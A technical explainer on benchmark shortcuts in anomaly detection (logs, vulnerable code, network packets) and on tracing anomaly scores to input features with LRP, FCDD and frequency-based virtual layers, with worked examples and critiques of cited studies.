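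They also built a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, in which each test series has exactly one anomaly for the detector to locate. In one series, a recording of a patient's pulse, they confirmed the anomaly using a heart trace made at the same time. In another, they created the anomaly by replacing a single right-foot step with a left-foot step from the same person, who had a limp. They deliberately left in a few easy cases.

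*PaAno* (2026) tests a new detector on a more recent benchmark, TSB-AD (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024), and credits the benchmark with correcting inconsistent labels and using more realistic assumptions about where and how often anomalies occur. *PaAno* lists the assumption that an anomaly occurs only once as a flaw, while Wu and Keogh consider one anomaly per test series ideal. Having exactly one makes scoring simple, but a detector designed for this case never has to decide whether to raise an alarm. Wu and Keogh accept that false alarms would need a separate test.

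### Counting events in log files

Computer systems record their activity in log files. Before looking for anomalies, researchers usually strip out details such as addresses and identifiers, which leaves a sequence of event types. Many recent detectors use deep learning to find events in an unusual order.

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined six public datasets and found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of log events, and that high detection rates didn't require advanced methods.

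The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* includes results for several simple detectors. Its HDFS dataset contains 575,061 event sequences from a distributed file system, of which 16,838 are anomalous. One detector ignores the order of events and compares only how often each event type occurs. Trained on about 1% of the normal sequences, it reached an F1 of 0.958, catching 16,646 anomalies with 1,283 false alarms.

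On BGL, a log from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, an even simpler rule reached an F1 of 0.993 by flagging any event type that didn't appear in a small sample of normal events. The same rule reached only 0.527 on HDFS, so the failure of one simple rule doesn't show that a benchmark is difficult.

An unfamiliar message may be a real sign of failure, so the BGL result doesn't necessarily reveal an artefact. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) found that most anomalies in BGL and two similar datasets were easy to identify from the type of message. But BGL also had many anomalies that depended on context, and deep-learning detectors were better at finding those. A single score for the whole dataset can hide this advantage.

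The way researchers split the data makes these benchmarks even easier. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found only 589 different combinations of event counts in all of HDFS. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sequences had exactly the same counts as a training sequence.

They trained six classifiers on labelled examples and compared random splits with stricter ones. For HDFS, they kept all sequences with the same counts on one side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest.

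| Average precision, mean of five runs | HDFS, random | HDFS, grouped by counts | BGL, random | BGL, in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Event counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Event counts, boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, neural network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
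| Message wording, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Message wording, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Logistic regression on event counts, one of the simplest models in the table, had the highest average on the grouped HDFS data. The models' ranking is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24. The mix of normal and anomalous sequences also changed from one grouping to the next.

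On BGL in time order, the boosted trees did much better with the wording of the messages than with event counts. A more complex description of the data may therefore help when the test is harder, although event counts did better in the earliest of several test periods that Xiao and colleagues tried. Removing repeated examples does not explain all of the drop on BGL. The log itself had also changed, as more than half of the anomalous test windows contained a message type that first appeared after the training period.

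### Counting words in vulnerable code

Simple baselines also do well at finding security flaws in source code. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* compares VulDeePecker, a neural network for this task, with a linear classifier that uses short runs of code symbols. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, which has about 18 times as many parameters, caught 81.8%. The researchers had already noticed that 115 of the 116 snippets that reserved a block of memory of size 32 were in the harmless class.

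Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, removed even more information by training boosted decision trees only on how many times each word appeared in a function, a self-contained piece of a program. This took 30 minutes on a laptop. On BigVul, one of the two most popular datasets in their survey of 81 papers, the trees reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published method.

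On Devign, the other dataset, word counts reached an F1 of 0.62 and the best published method 0.68. F1 is a poor measure here because nearly 48% of the functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.65 if the test data had the same mix. Accuracy is more informative. It is about 52% for calling every function safe, 63.2% for word counts and 67.6% for the best published method. Word counts therefore account for most of the best method's improvement over guessing, though that improvement is small.

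Risse and colleagues also argue that it makes little sense to ask a model whether a function is vulnerable from its code alone. They checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 151 contained a vulnerability. To confirm each of those 151, they needed information from outside the function, such as whether other code checks a value before passing it in. If the function alone doesn't contain the answer, a model that scores well on it must be using something else that is correlated with the label.

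They acknowledge that they haven't proved that existing detectors rely on the same cues as their word counter, but they later call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good performance. That claim is too strong. Some words may be real but weak signs of risk, because code that handles a lot of memory has more opportunities for memory errors.

By contrast, on the third dataset, DiverseVul, word counts reached an F1 of only 0.11, while the best method reached 0.48. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer exploitable cues, but the experiment shows only that this simple model can't exploit whatever cues are there.

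### BiasSeeker: checking packet fields against the label

A person has to think of a simple rule before testing it. *Bias in the Shadows* introduced BiasSeeker in January 2026, which instead measures how closely each field in a network packet is associated with the label, without needing a trained model. BiasSeeker is meant for classifying encrypted traffic, for example by app or malware family, rather than for one-class detectors.

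BiasSeeker starts from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing a field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

This is zero if the field and the label are independent. Fields with many different values can get a high score by chance, however, so BiasSeeker uses *adjusted mutual information* (AMI):

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I(X; Y)]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I(X; Y)])

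Here E[I(X; Y)] is the average mutual information over random shuffles of the labels, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a quantity is. A score near 0 means no more association than chance would produce, and 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A field with two values that match the classes exactly has 1 bit of mutual information and an AMI of about 1. A serial number that is different for every packet also has 1 bit, because each number in the dataset belongs to only one class. But its mutual information stays at 1 bit however the labels are shuffled, so the numerator of the AMI is zero, and so is the AMI.

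BiasSeeker ranks the fields by AMI, and a person then sorts the top ones into three classes of suspect:

- *Data-leakage identifiers* reveal the label because of how people collected or labelled the traffic. They include addresses, ports and the server name that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection.
- *Relative artefacts* are fields whose absolute values identify a session, such as timestamps and sequence numbers. The differences between packets can still be useful, since they reveal packet lengths and the time between packets.
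- *Task-agnostic fields* reflect the network or the machines more than the type of traffic. Examples are time-to-live, checksums and TCP window size.

For relative artefacts, the researchers replaced the absolute values with differences and measured how far the AMI fell. It fell most for malware datasets and least for VPN traffic. For task-agnostic fields, they compared the same apps on different networks. Between a fast, stable network and a slow one that lost packets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 2.36 for the distribution of window sizes and 0.06 for that of TCP data lengths.

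Across 19 public datasets, addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top in all three tasks, which were identifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted apps. The researchers then hid suspect fields from a pre-trained neural network and a decision tree on six of the datasets. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points.

The results for server names are less clear. The paper reports consistent drops in accuracy after removing either kind of identifier, but it rose slightly in four of the 12 comparisons when the researchers replaced server names with zeros.

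A high AMI alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a real signal, because a good feature should also be closely associated with the label. For example, a server name is a sensible way to recognise an app but a fragile way to recognise malware whose operators can change it, and the AMI could be identical in both cases. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the task or data from another network, and the researchers accept that a person still has to make the final decision.

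A low AMI doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The paper argues that a field used as a shortcut must share some information with the label and should therefore appear near the top of the ranking. But suppose two equally common classes of traffic come from 64 equally busy addresses, each sending only one class. The address determines the class, yet its AMI is only about 1/6, because the address has 6 bits of entropy and the label has 1.

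Fields can also reveal the label only in combination, as location did in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons. Knowing only whether an object is on the left or right, or only whether it is at the top or bottom, doesn't help tell a star from a moon. Each field would have an AMI of about zero, although together they identify every object. A check that tests one field at a time would miss this shortcut.

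## How an anomaly score is traced back to input features

Checking a dataset can show which cues are available, but not which ones a particular detector uses. To find out, researchers divide the anomaly score of a single input among that input's features, such as the pixels of a photograph. If a detector flags a cracked part but most of the score falls on the background, the detector is probably relying on the wrong features.

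Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which exposed the watermark in the horse pictures, traces a neural network's output back to its input features. Many anomaly detectors aren't neural networks, though, and instead measure how far an input is from normal examples. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) rewrote three common kinds of detector in the same layered form, so that one procedure can explain all of them.

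### Three detectors in one form

*Kernel density estimation* (KDE) is a density-based method. It places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every training example uⱼ and adds up the bumps to estimate how common inputs like x are. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) bumps, the density is proportional to

Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)

Here ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences over all features. The *stiffness* γ sets the width of the bumps, and a large γ makes them narrow. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by γ gives the anomaly score, up to a constant:

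s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)

This is a *soft minimum* of the squared distances. If γ is large, the nearest training example dominates the sum, so the score is close to the squared distance to that example. If γ is small, all the training examples count about equally.

For an autoencoder, which is reconstruction-based, the score is the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt copy r(x):

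s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

A *deep one-class model* is boundary-based. A neural network φ turns the input into a list of learned features, and training pulls the normal examples towards the origin of that feature space. The score is the squared distance from the origin:

s(x) = ‖φ(x)‖²

All three scores contain a squared distance. They differ in whether a network processes the input first, what the detector measures the distance to, and whether it combines several distances.

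| Detector | Feature layer | Distance layer | Pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | none | distance to each training example | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | none | distance to the reconstruction | none |
| Deep one-class model | neural network | distance to the origin | none |

The method began with one-class support vector machines, which also compare an input with stored training examples. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) explains why a minimum over distances suits anomalies. A picture is anomalous only if it is far from even the nearest stored example, so the score depends on the smallest distance. By contrast, a program can recognise an aeroplane if the picture matches any one of its stored aeroplanes, so recognition depends on the largest similarity.

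The logarithm also matters because the density flattens out near zero far from the data, even as inputs become more anomalous. The logarithmic score keeps growing with distance, so it can still be divided among the features.

### The backward pass

LRP starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron whose output and relevance are both 4, they receive relevance of 3, 2 and −1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the features' shares add up to the model's output.

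Distances and soft minimums need their own rules, which Kauffmann and colleagues derive from Taylor expansions. A Taylor expansion approximates a function using its value and slopes at a reference point. They choose a point where the function is zero, so that the whole score can be divided among the inputs.

For KDE, the backward pass starts at the soft minimum, which divides the score among the training examples:

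Rⱼ = pⱼ × s(x), where pⱼ = exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−γ‖x − uₖ‖²)

Subtracting s(x) from every squared distance gives the reference point, where the soft minimum is zero. The slopes pⱼ stay constant during this subtraction because they depend only on the differences between the distances. Each training example's relevance is therefore its slope times s(x). Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) call this "min-take-most" because the nearest examples get the most relevance.

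Next, each training example divides its share among the features in proportion to the squared differences:

Rᵢⱼ = Rⱼ × (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here uⱼᵢ is the value of feature i in training example j. Adding up Rᵢⱼ over all training examples gives the relevance of feature i. This step needs a second-order expansion because the slope of a squared distance is zero where the distance is zero. The 2018 paper derived the same proportions by instead averaging the slopes along a straight line from the training example to the input.

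An autoencoder has no pooling layer and only one distance, so feature i simply gets (xᵢ − rᵢ(x))². In a deep one-class model, the squared distance gives φₖ(x)² to each learned feature k, and standard LRP carries this down through the network:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + λwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + λwᵢₖ⁺)] × Rₖ

In this formula, aⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and wⱼₖ⁺ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With λ = 0, this is the proportional rule from the example above. A larger λ gives more weight to positive contributions, which tends to make heatmaps more stable. With λ = 1, the contributions of 3, 2 and −1 would count as 6, 4 and −1, and the inputs would receive 2.67, 1.78 and −0.44.

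The procedure takes a single pass back through the detector and requires no retraining, whereas black-box methods have to run the detector many times on altered inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two normal training examples, (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the input is x = (3, 1). Its squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10 from (0, 0) and 0² + 1² = 1 from (3, 0). The input differs from the nearest example, (3, 0), only in feature 2.

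The calculation below uses the soft minimum from the 2024 paper, which takes the mean over the N training examples instead of the sum:

s(x) = −(1/γ) log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)]

The two versions differ by a constant, (log N)/γ, so they rank inputs identically. The constant still affects the explanation, because the backward pass divides it among the features along with the rest of the score. With the sum and a stiffness of 0.01, the score would be −63.9, and the features would receive shares of a negative number.

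At a stiffness of 1, the score is −log[(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹)/2], or about 1.69. The example at (3, 0) receives 99.99% of this score, and all of that share goes to feature 2, the only feature in which the example differs from the input.

At a stiffness of 0.01, the score is −100 × log[(e⁻⁰·¹ + e⁻⁰·⁰¹)/2], or about 5.40. The point (0, 0) receives 47.8% of the score, or 2.58, and (3, 0) receives 52.2%. Feature 1 accounts for nine tenths of the squared distance to (0, 0), so it receives 2.32 of the 2.58.

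| Stiffness | Score | Share of (0, 0) | Share of (3, 0) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.0002 | 1.69 | 0.0002 | 1.69 |
| 0.01 | 5.40 | 2.58 | 2.82 | 2.32 | 3.08 |

The value of feature 1 is not unusual, since a training example has exactly the same value. The broad kernel still assigns 43% of the score to feature 1 because it compares the input with all the training examples about equally, and so in effect with their average, (1.5, 0).

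Moving the input to (1.5, 1) confirms that the detector behaves this way. The input is then further from its nearest normal example, and the narrow kernel's score rises from 1.69 to 3.25. The broad kernel's score falls from 5.40 to 3.25 because the input is now closer to the average.

In a photograph, an input feature might be a pixel of ordinary wood grain. Ruff and colleagues found that a kernel density estimator gave high relevance to the grain of a stained board instead of the stain.

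### How far to trust the shares

The broad kernel in the example depends on feature 1 even more than the shares suggest. Both training examples have a 0 in feature 2, so that feature adds exactly 1 to both distances. Adding 1 to every distance adds 1 to the soft minimum, so the score separates exactly into two parts:

s(x) = 1 + softmin(9, 0) = 1.00 + 4.40

Feature 1 accounts for 4.40 of the score, or 81%, and feature 2 for the remaining 1.00. The backward pass assigns 43% to feature 1. The training example at (3, 0) already scores 4.40, so the genuine anomaly in feature 2 adds only 1.00.

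The error comes from an approximation. Writing dⱼ for the squared distance to training example j, its share of the score is

Rⱼ = pⱼ × s(x) = pⱼdⱼ + pⱼ(s(x) − dⱼ)

To pass this share on to the features, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) treat pⱼ as a constant, although it changes with the input, and set the second term to zero. They justify this by showing that the second term approaches zero as the stiffness goes to infinity. But at a stiffness of 0.01, the second term for (0, 0) is −2.20, almost as large as the share.

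Detectors for real images can be fairly broad. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) set the stiffness so that the *perplexity*, roughly the number of training examples that share the score, averages a quarter of the training set. In the worked example, the perplexity is 1.0 at the higher stiffness and 2.0 at the lower one. But the second term is also small when the distances are similar, as they often are for images with many thousands of pixels, so the shares may be more accurate for photographs than for this example.

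The shares in both splits of the 5.40 add up to the score, so the sum can't be used to choose between them. Conservation only ensures that the backward pass neither loses nor adds relevance.

For the autoencoder, the backward pass makes a stronger assumption. It treats the reconstruction r(x) as fixed, although r(x) depends on the whole input. Suppose an autoencoder compresses three pixels to their average and rebuilds all three from it, so that it reproduces any evenly grey patch perfectly. Given the pixels (0, 0, 6), it returns (2, 2, 2), and the squared errors are 4, 4 and 16. The two ordinary pixels together get a third of the relevance, although the bright one caused all three errors. The heatmap shows where the reconstruction is wrong, which is not always where the anomaly is.

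For the deep one-class model, the frozen terms are sums over many neurons. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that each neuron has only a small effect on such a sum, so treating the sum as constant should introduce little error. This is plausible, but they don't calculate how large the error is.

### Tests of the method

Kauffmann and colleagues (2018) tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. They trained a one-class support vector machine on pairs of small images, with a handwritten digit of one class on the left and a blank on the right. When they put a second digit in the blank half, the relevance fell mainly on that half. When they also replaced the left digit with one from another class, both halves received relevance. A simpler detector, which modelled each pixel separately, largely ignored the wrong digit on the left. Normal pairs also received a little relevance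 in both cases, although they should have received none.

They also adapted *pixel-flipping*, a test that removes features in order of relevance and records how quickly the output drops. To remove a feature, they deleted its difference from every stored example, which can only bring the input closer to those examples. Blacking out a pixel wouldn't work, because a black pixel may itself look anomalous. They report that their method outperformed several alternatives, including edge detection and *sensitivity analysis*, which uses the squared slope of the score.

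Sensitivity analysis fails at (1.5, 0), halfway between the two training examples. The score there is 2.25, but its slope is zero in both directions, so sensitivity analysis gives neither feature any relevance. The backward pass correctly gives all 2.25 to feature 1.

Pixel-flipping can also reveal errors in the backward pass. In the worked example at low stiffness, the backward pass ranks feature 2 first, but removing that feature lowers the score only from 5.40 to 4.40. Removing feature 1 instead lowers it to 1.00.

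Detectors that learn from labelled attacks need a different rewriting, because they weigh two classes against each other. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, provide one for support vector machines and for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which let the closest training examples vote. Their network compares pairs of stored examples, with uᵢ from one class and uⱼ from the other:

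zᵢⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖²

Each comparison is positive when the input is closer to uᵢ. The squares of x cancel out, so it is linear and LRP can divide it among the features. For support vector machines, the network also adds a constant that reflects the weights of the two examples.

Bley and colleagues freeze the pooling shares too, and they note that this is especially accurate when a single pair dominates. Lowering the stiffness in their backward pass spreads the relevance more evenly over the pairs. Another setting moves the reference point of the Taylor expansion, and intermediate reference points gave the most accurate explanations in their tests. Different settings of the explanation method can therefore produce different attributions for the same prediction from the same classifier.

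### Virtual layers: from pixels to frequencies

A pixel heatmap shows where in an image the detector responded, but not what kind of pattern it responded to. Faint noise across the whole image, for example, produces a faint heatmap everywhere. The noise is easier to recognise after the image is split into low frequencies, which describe broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail.

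Retraining the detector on frequencies would produce a different detector. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, instead put two extra steps in front of the existing model f. One step converts the input to frequencies with a transformation T, and the other converts it straight back:

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

Converting the input to frequencies and back before it enters the model leaves every prediction exactly the same. It also adds a layer that represents the input as frequencies, and the backward pass can stop there. The total relevance is the same whether it is assigned to frequencies or to the original input features.

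To test this, Vielhaben and colleagues planted a shortcut in recordings of spoken digits by adding noise only to the zeros. A network trained on these recordings classified 98% of noisy samples as zero, whatever the digit. Its overall accuracy was about 94%, the same as that of a network trained on clean recordings. The relevance over time looked similar for both networks, except that the one with the shortcut also used the silence before and after the word. The difference was obvious in the relevance over frequency, which for the network with the shortcut was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

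In another test, a network had to detect certain frequencies in an artificial signal. With little noise, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies, and with strong noise 80% did. Splitting the signal into short windows showed when each frequency mattered, but the shortest windows reduced the low-noise figure to 36%, because neighbouring frequencies can't be told apart in a short stretch of signal.

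Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that sorts heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test beats, the most relevant frequency was zero, which is the average level of the signal. They call this a Clever Hans strategy because cardiologists look at the shape of the beat instead. The network clearly relies on the average, but the average may not be an artefact, since the shape of a beat also affects it.

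For distance-based anomaly detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) use the *discrete cosine transform*, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns vₖ. The patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so they preserve squared distances:

‖x − uⱼ‖² = Σₖ [vₖ · (x − uⱼ)]²

Each frequency then gets its part of this sum, just as each pixel gets its squared difference. The calculation also works for pixels and frequencies jointly. In the worked example, the input differs from (0, 0) by (3, 1). With only two pixels there are two wave patterns, one for their common level, (1, 1)/√2, and one for the contrast between them, (1, −1)/√2. The squared distance of 10 divides as follows:

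| | Common level | Contrast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The row totals form the ordinary pixel heatmap, and the column totals give each frequency's contribution. Individual entries can be negative even though every total is positive. Kauffmann and colleagues used this method to trace part of a defect detector's score to high-frequency noise. The method requires squared distances, so it doesn't directly apply to detectors that add up absolute differences.

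### A detector whose output is a heatmap

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* introduces Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a deep one-class model that needs no backward pass to trace its score back to the image, because its output is already a coarse heatmap. The network computes each output value from a limited patch of the image, called the value's *receptive field*. The output is therefore a small grid with the same layout as the image, in which the bottom left cell describes the bottom left corner.

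If φ(X) is the network's output for image X, the heatmap is

A(X) = √(φ(X)² + 1) − 1

calculated separately for each cell. A cell is zero if the network's output there is zero, and grows as the output moves away from zero in either direction. The anomaly score is the sum of all the cells, so each cell's value is exactly its contribution to the score, without any frozen constants.

The training loss depends on the average cell value a. For a normal image, the loss is a itself, so training pushes the cell values towards zero. For an anomaly, the loss is −log(1 − e⁻ᵃ), which falls from 2.35 at a = 0.1 to 0.05 at a = 3, so training pushes the cell values up.

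FCDD therefore needs some anomalies to learn from. The researchers used unrelated photographs or, when the task was to detect manufacturing defects, normal images with coloured blobs scattered over them. To enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image, they spread each cell's value around the centre of its receptive field with a fixed blur.

The restricted design makes detection slightly worse. On ImageNet, FCDD had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 for a similar model without the restriction. Its heatmaps were tested on MVTec, a set of product photographs with defects marked by hand. Scored pixel by pixel, they reached an AUROC of 0.92, while the best earlier methods in the comparison averaged 0.89. Adding one marked example of each type of defect to the training data raised FCDD's score to 0.96.

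The size of the receptive field limits how precise the heatmap can be. Enlarging it from 53 to 243 pixels reduced the pixel-level AUROC from 0.88 to 0.75. A cell also can't show which pixels inside its patch mattered, whereas LRP assigns relevance to individual pixels. FCDD explains only its own anomaly scores, so it can't be used to examine another detector already in use.

The researchers trained FCDD with PASCAL VOC horses as the anomalies, so that a sound detector's heatmaps would cover the horses. In several pictures, FCDD instead highlighted the watermark in the lower left corner and gave the rest of the image low values. Where there were bars or fences, it scored them higher than the horse.

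FCDD was trained with labelled horse pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector trained only on normal pictures would rely on the watermark. The evidence is also a selection of example heatmaps, with no count of how many horses the detector recognised by the watermark. Since the score is the sum of the cells, the high values in the corner certainly contributed to it. But the receptive fields of those cells may cover more than the watermark. Only erasing the watermark, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their classifier, would show how much of the score depended on it.

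## How a detector's design makes it use the wrong features

A heatmap is much easier to judge when the true location of the anomaly is known, so Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) applied their backward pass to MNIST-C and MVTec, two image collections where it is known.

MNIST-C consists of handwritten digits altered in fifteen ways, such as blurring, rotation or an added dotted line. Comparing an altered digit with the original shows exactly which pixels changed. MVTec, the set of product photographs with hand-marked defects, covers fifteen kinds of product and material, including bottles, zippers and wood.

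The researchers trained one detector of each kind. For kernel density estimation (KDE), they chose the stiffness that gave held-out normal images the highest likelihood. The autoencoder compressed a digit to 64 numbers and a product photograph to 512. The deep one-class model took its features from an existing classifier, trained on handwritten letters for MNIST-C and on ordinary photographs for MVTec. A final layer rescaled these features. The researchers tuned this layer on a validation set that included some anomalies, which gave the deep model information the other two didn't have.

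The average AUROC over the fifteen MVTec categories was 63.6% for KDE, 63.1% for the autoencoder and 87.9% for the deep model. Results varied widely between categories. KDE reached 94.7% on wood, the best of the three models, but only 33.3% on metal nuts, where it usually gave defective nuts lower anomaly scores than good ones.

### The Clever Hans score

To find cases where good detection went with a poor explanation, Kauffmann and colleagues defined

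Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity

with both quantities in per cent. The cosine similarity compares the heatmap h with the true anomaly mask m, pixel by pixel:

cos(h, m) = Σᵢ hᵢmᵢ / (√Σᵢ hᵢ² × √Σᵢ mᵢ²)

The similarity is 100% if the heatmap is proportional to the mask and 0% if the two don't overlap. It can't fall below zero because the researchers removed negative relevance first.

The autoencoder's highest Clever Hans score was 69.1, on bottles, where its AUROC was 95.0%. Subtracting the score from the AUROC gives a similarity of only 25.9%. The deep model's highest score was 76.0, on toothbrushes, where its AUROC was 96.4% and its similarity was 20.4%. The table gives the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec, with similarity calculated the same way.

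| Detector | Category | AUROC (%) | Clever Hans score | Similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| KDE | grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| KDE | zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
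| Deep one-class | zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

Scores on MNIST-C were lower. The highest was 59.7, for the deep model on digits with inverted stripes, which it detected perfectly.

### Bottles, wood and zippers

The autoencoder gave a high anomaly score to a picture, taken from above, of a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but its heatmap highlighted fine details around the outside of the bottle. On a wooden board with small perforations, KDE responded mostly to the grain. The deep model flagged a zipper that had come open, but mainly because of the border between the fabric and the white background.

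Detectors also used the wrong features on digits. One MNIST-C alteration keeps only the outline of a digit, so its interior turns from white to black. The autoencoder's heatmap highlighted the outline but not the interior. For a digit with a dotted line through it, KDE's heatmap highlighted the line but also the whole area of the digit.

These are individual pictures from the categories with the highest Clever Hans scores, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Because each detector failed in a different way, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the cause in how the detectors work.

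### Kernel density estimation and the average image

Their explanation for KDE starts from the *concentration of distances*: with many features, the distances between randomly chosen points become nearly equal, relative to their size. Let dⱼ be the squared distance from the input x to training example uⱼ, and d̄ the average of these distances. The KDE score can then be written as

s(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ(dⱼ − d̄))

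If every γ(dⱼ − d̄) is close to zero, exp(t) is approximately 1 + t. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the sum is about N, the number of training examples, and the logarithm becomes a constant. The average squared distance is itself the squared distance to the average example x̄ plus a constant for how spread out the examples are. So

s(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

The detector compares each image with the average of the normal images. Averaging many boards blurs out nearly all of the grain, because the stripes fall in different places on each board. Every real board therefore differs from the average along each of its stripes.

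The broad kernel in the example with two training points did the same. But the approximation holds only when γ times the deviations is small, and concentration alone doesn't ensure that, because as features are added, the deviations shrink relative to the average distance but can still grow in absolute terms.

The researchers' own way of choosing γ makes the condition hard to meet. For D features, the likelihood of the validation images is highest where

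γ × d* = D/2

Here d* is the squared distance to the training examples, weighted towards the nearest ones and averaged over the validation images. A digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so γ × d* is 392. For the approximation to work, the squared distances would have to differ by much less than 1/392, or about 0.26%. With this γ, a training digit whose squared distance is 1% greater than the nearest one's gets about 2% of the nearest one's weight. Unless something restricted the choice of γ, KDE would behave much more like a nearest-neighbour detector than one that measures distance from the average.

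The wood result doesn't depend on the approximation, though. No two boards have the same grain, so even the nearest training board differs from the input along most stripes. But adding enough training boards would, at least in principle, improve a nearest-neighbour detector, while it would not help one that compares every input with the average.

### Autoencoders and defects that are easy to rebuild

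Training an autoencoder does not ensure that it will fail to rebuild an anomaly. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the bottle detector could rebuild the large contamination more easily than some normal details at the edge, so most of the error was at the edge.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits a proof that linear autoencoders, which are equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), can reconstruct anomalies perfectly. A linear autoencoder keeps the few directions in which the normal data vary most and discards the rest. Any input that lies entirely along those directions comes back unchanged, however far it is from the normal data.

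Suppose normal examples lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder projects every input onto the line through them. It rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly and gives it a score of zero. It rebuilds (11, 9) as (10, 10), with a squared error of 1 in each coordinate. This input is about ten times as far from the origin as the furthest normal example, but that distance adds nothing to the score. Any alarm comes from the small difference between 11 and 9. The bottle case is similar, with the contamination corresponding to distance along the diagonal and the details at the edge to deviation from it.

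Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for images that it rebuilt too well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. Whether the problem appeared depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes disappeared in one round of training and came back in the next.

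Other researchers blame an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input to its output. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) tries to prevent this with a narrow, noisy bottleneck and a frequency filter. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder compressed each digit to two numbers, which makes copying difficult.

A good benchmark score doesn't rule out this weakness. PCA provably can't detect some anomalies, yet in tests by Ruff and colleagues it reached an AUROC of 97.4% on bottles and 98.3% on toothbrushes, where it outperformed the deep model.

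### Deep networks and lost directions

The deep model's features come from a classifier, and classifiers learn to ignore differences that don't help tell classes apart, such as lighting. If the feature network φ ignores a change v, then φ(x + v) = φ(x), and the anomaly score stays the same however abnormal the change is. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that a network built this way will almost certainly suppress some of the directions in which anomalies can occur.

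The AUROC figures fit this argument. KDE and the autoencoder separated brightened digits from ordinary ones perfectly, but the deep model's AUROC was 13.7%. On digits covered in fog, the autoencoder reached 100% and the deep model 17.4%. Ignoring brightness would give about 50%, so the deep model's features must also have moved these digits closer to its representation of normal data.

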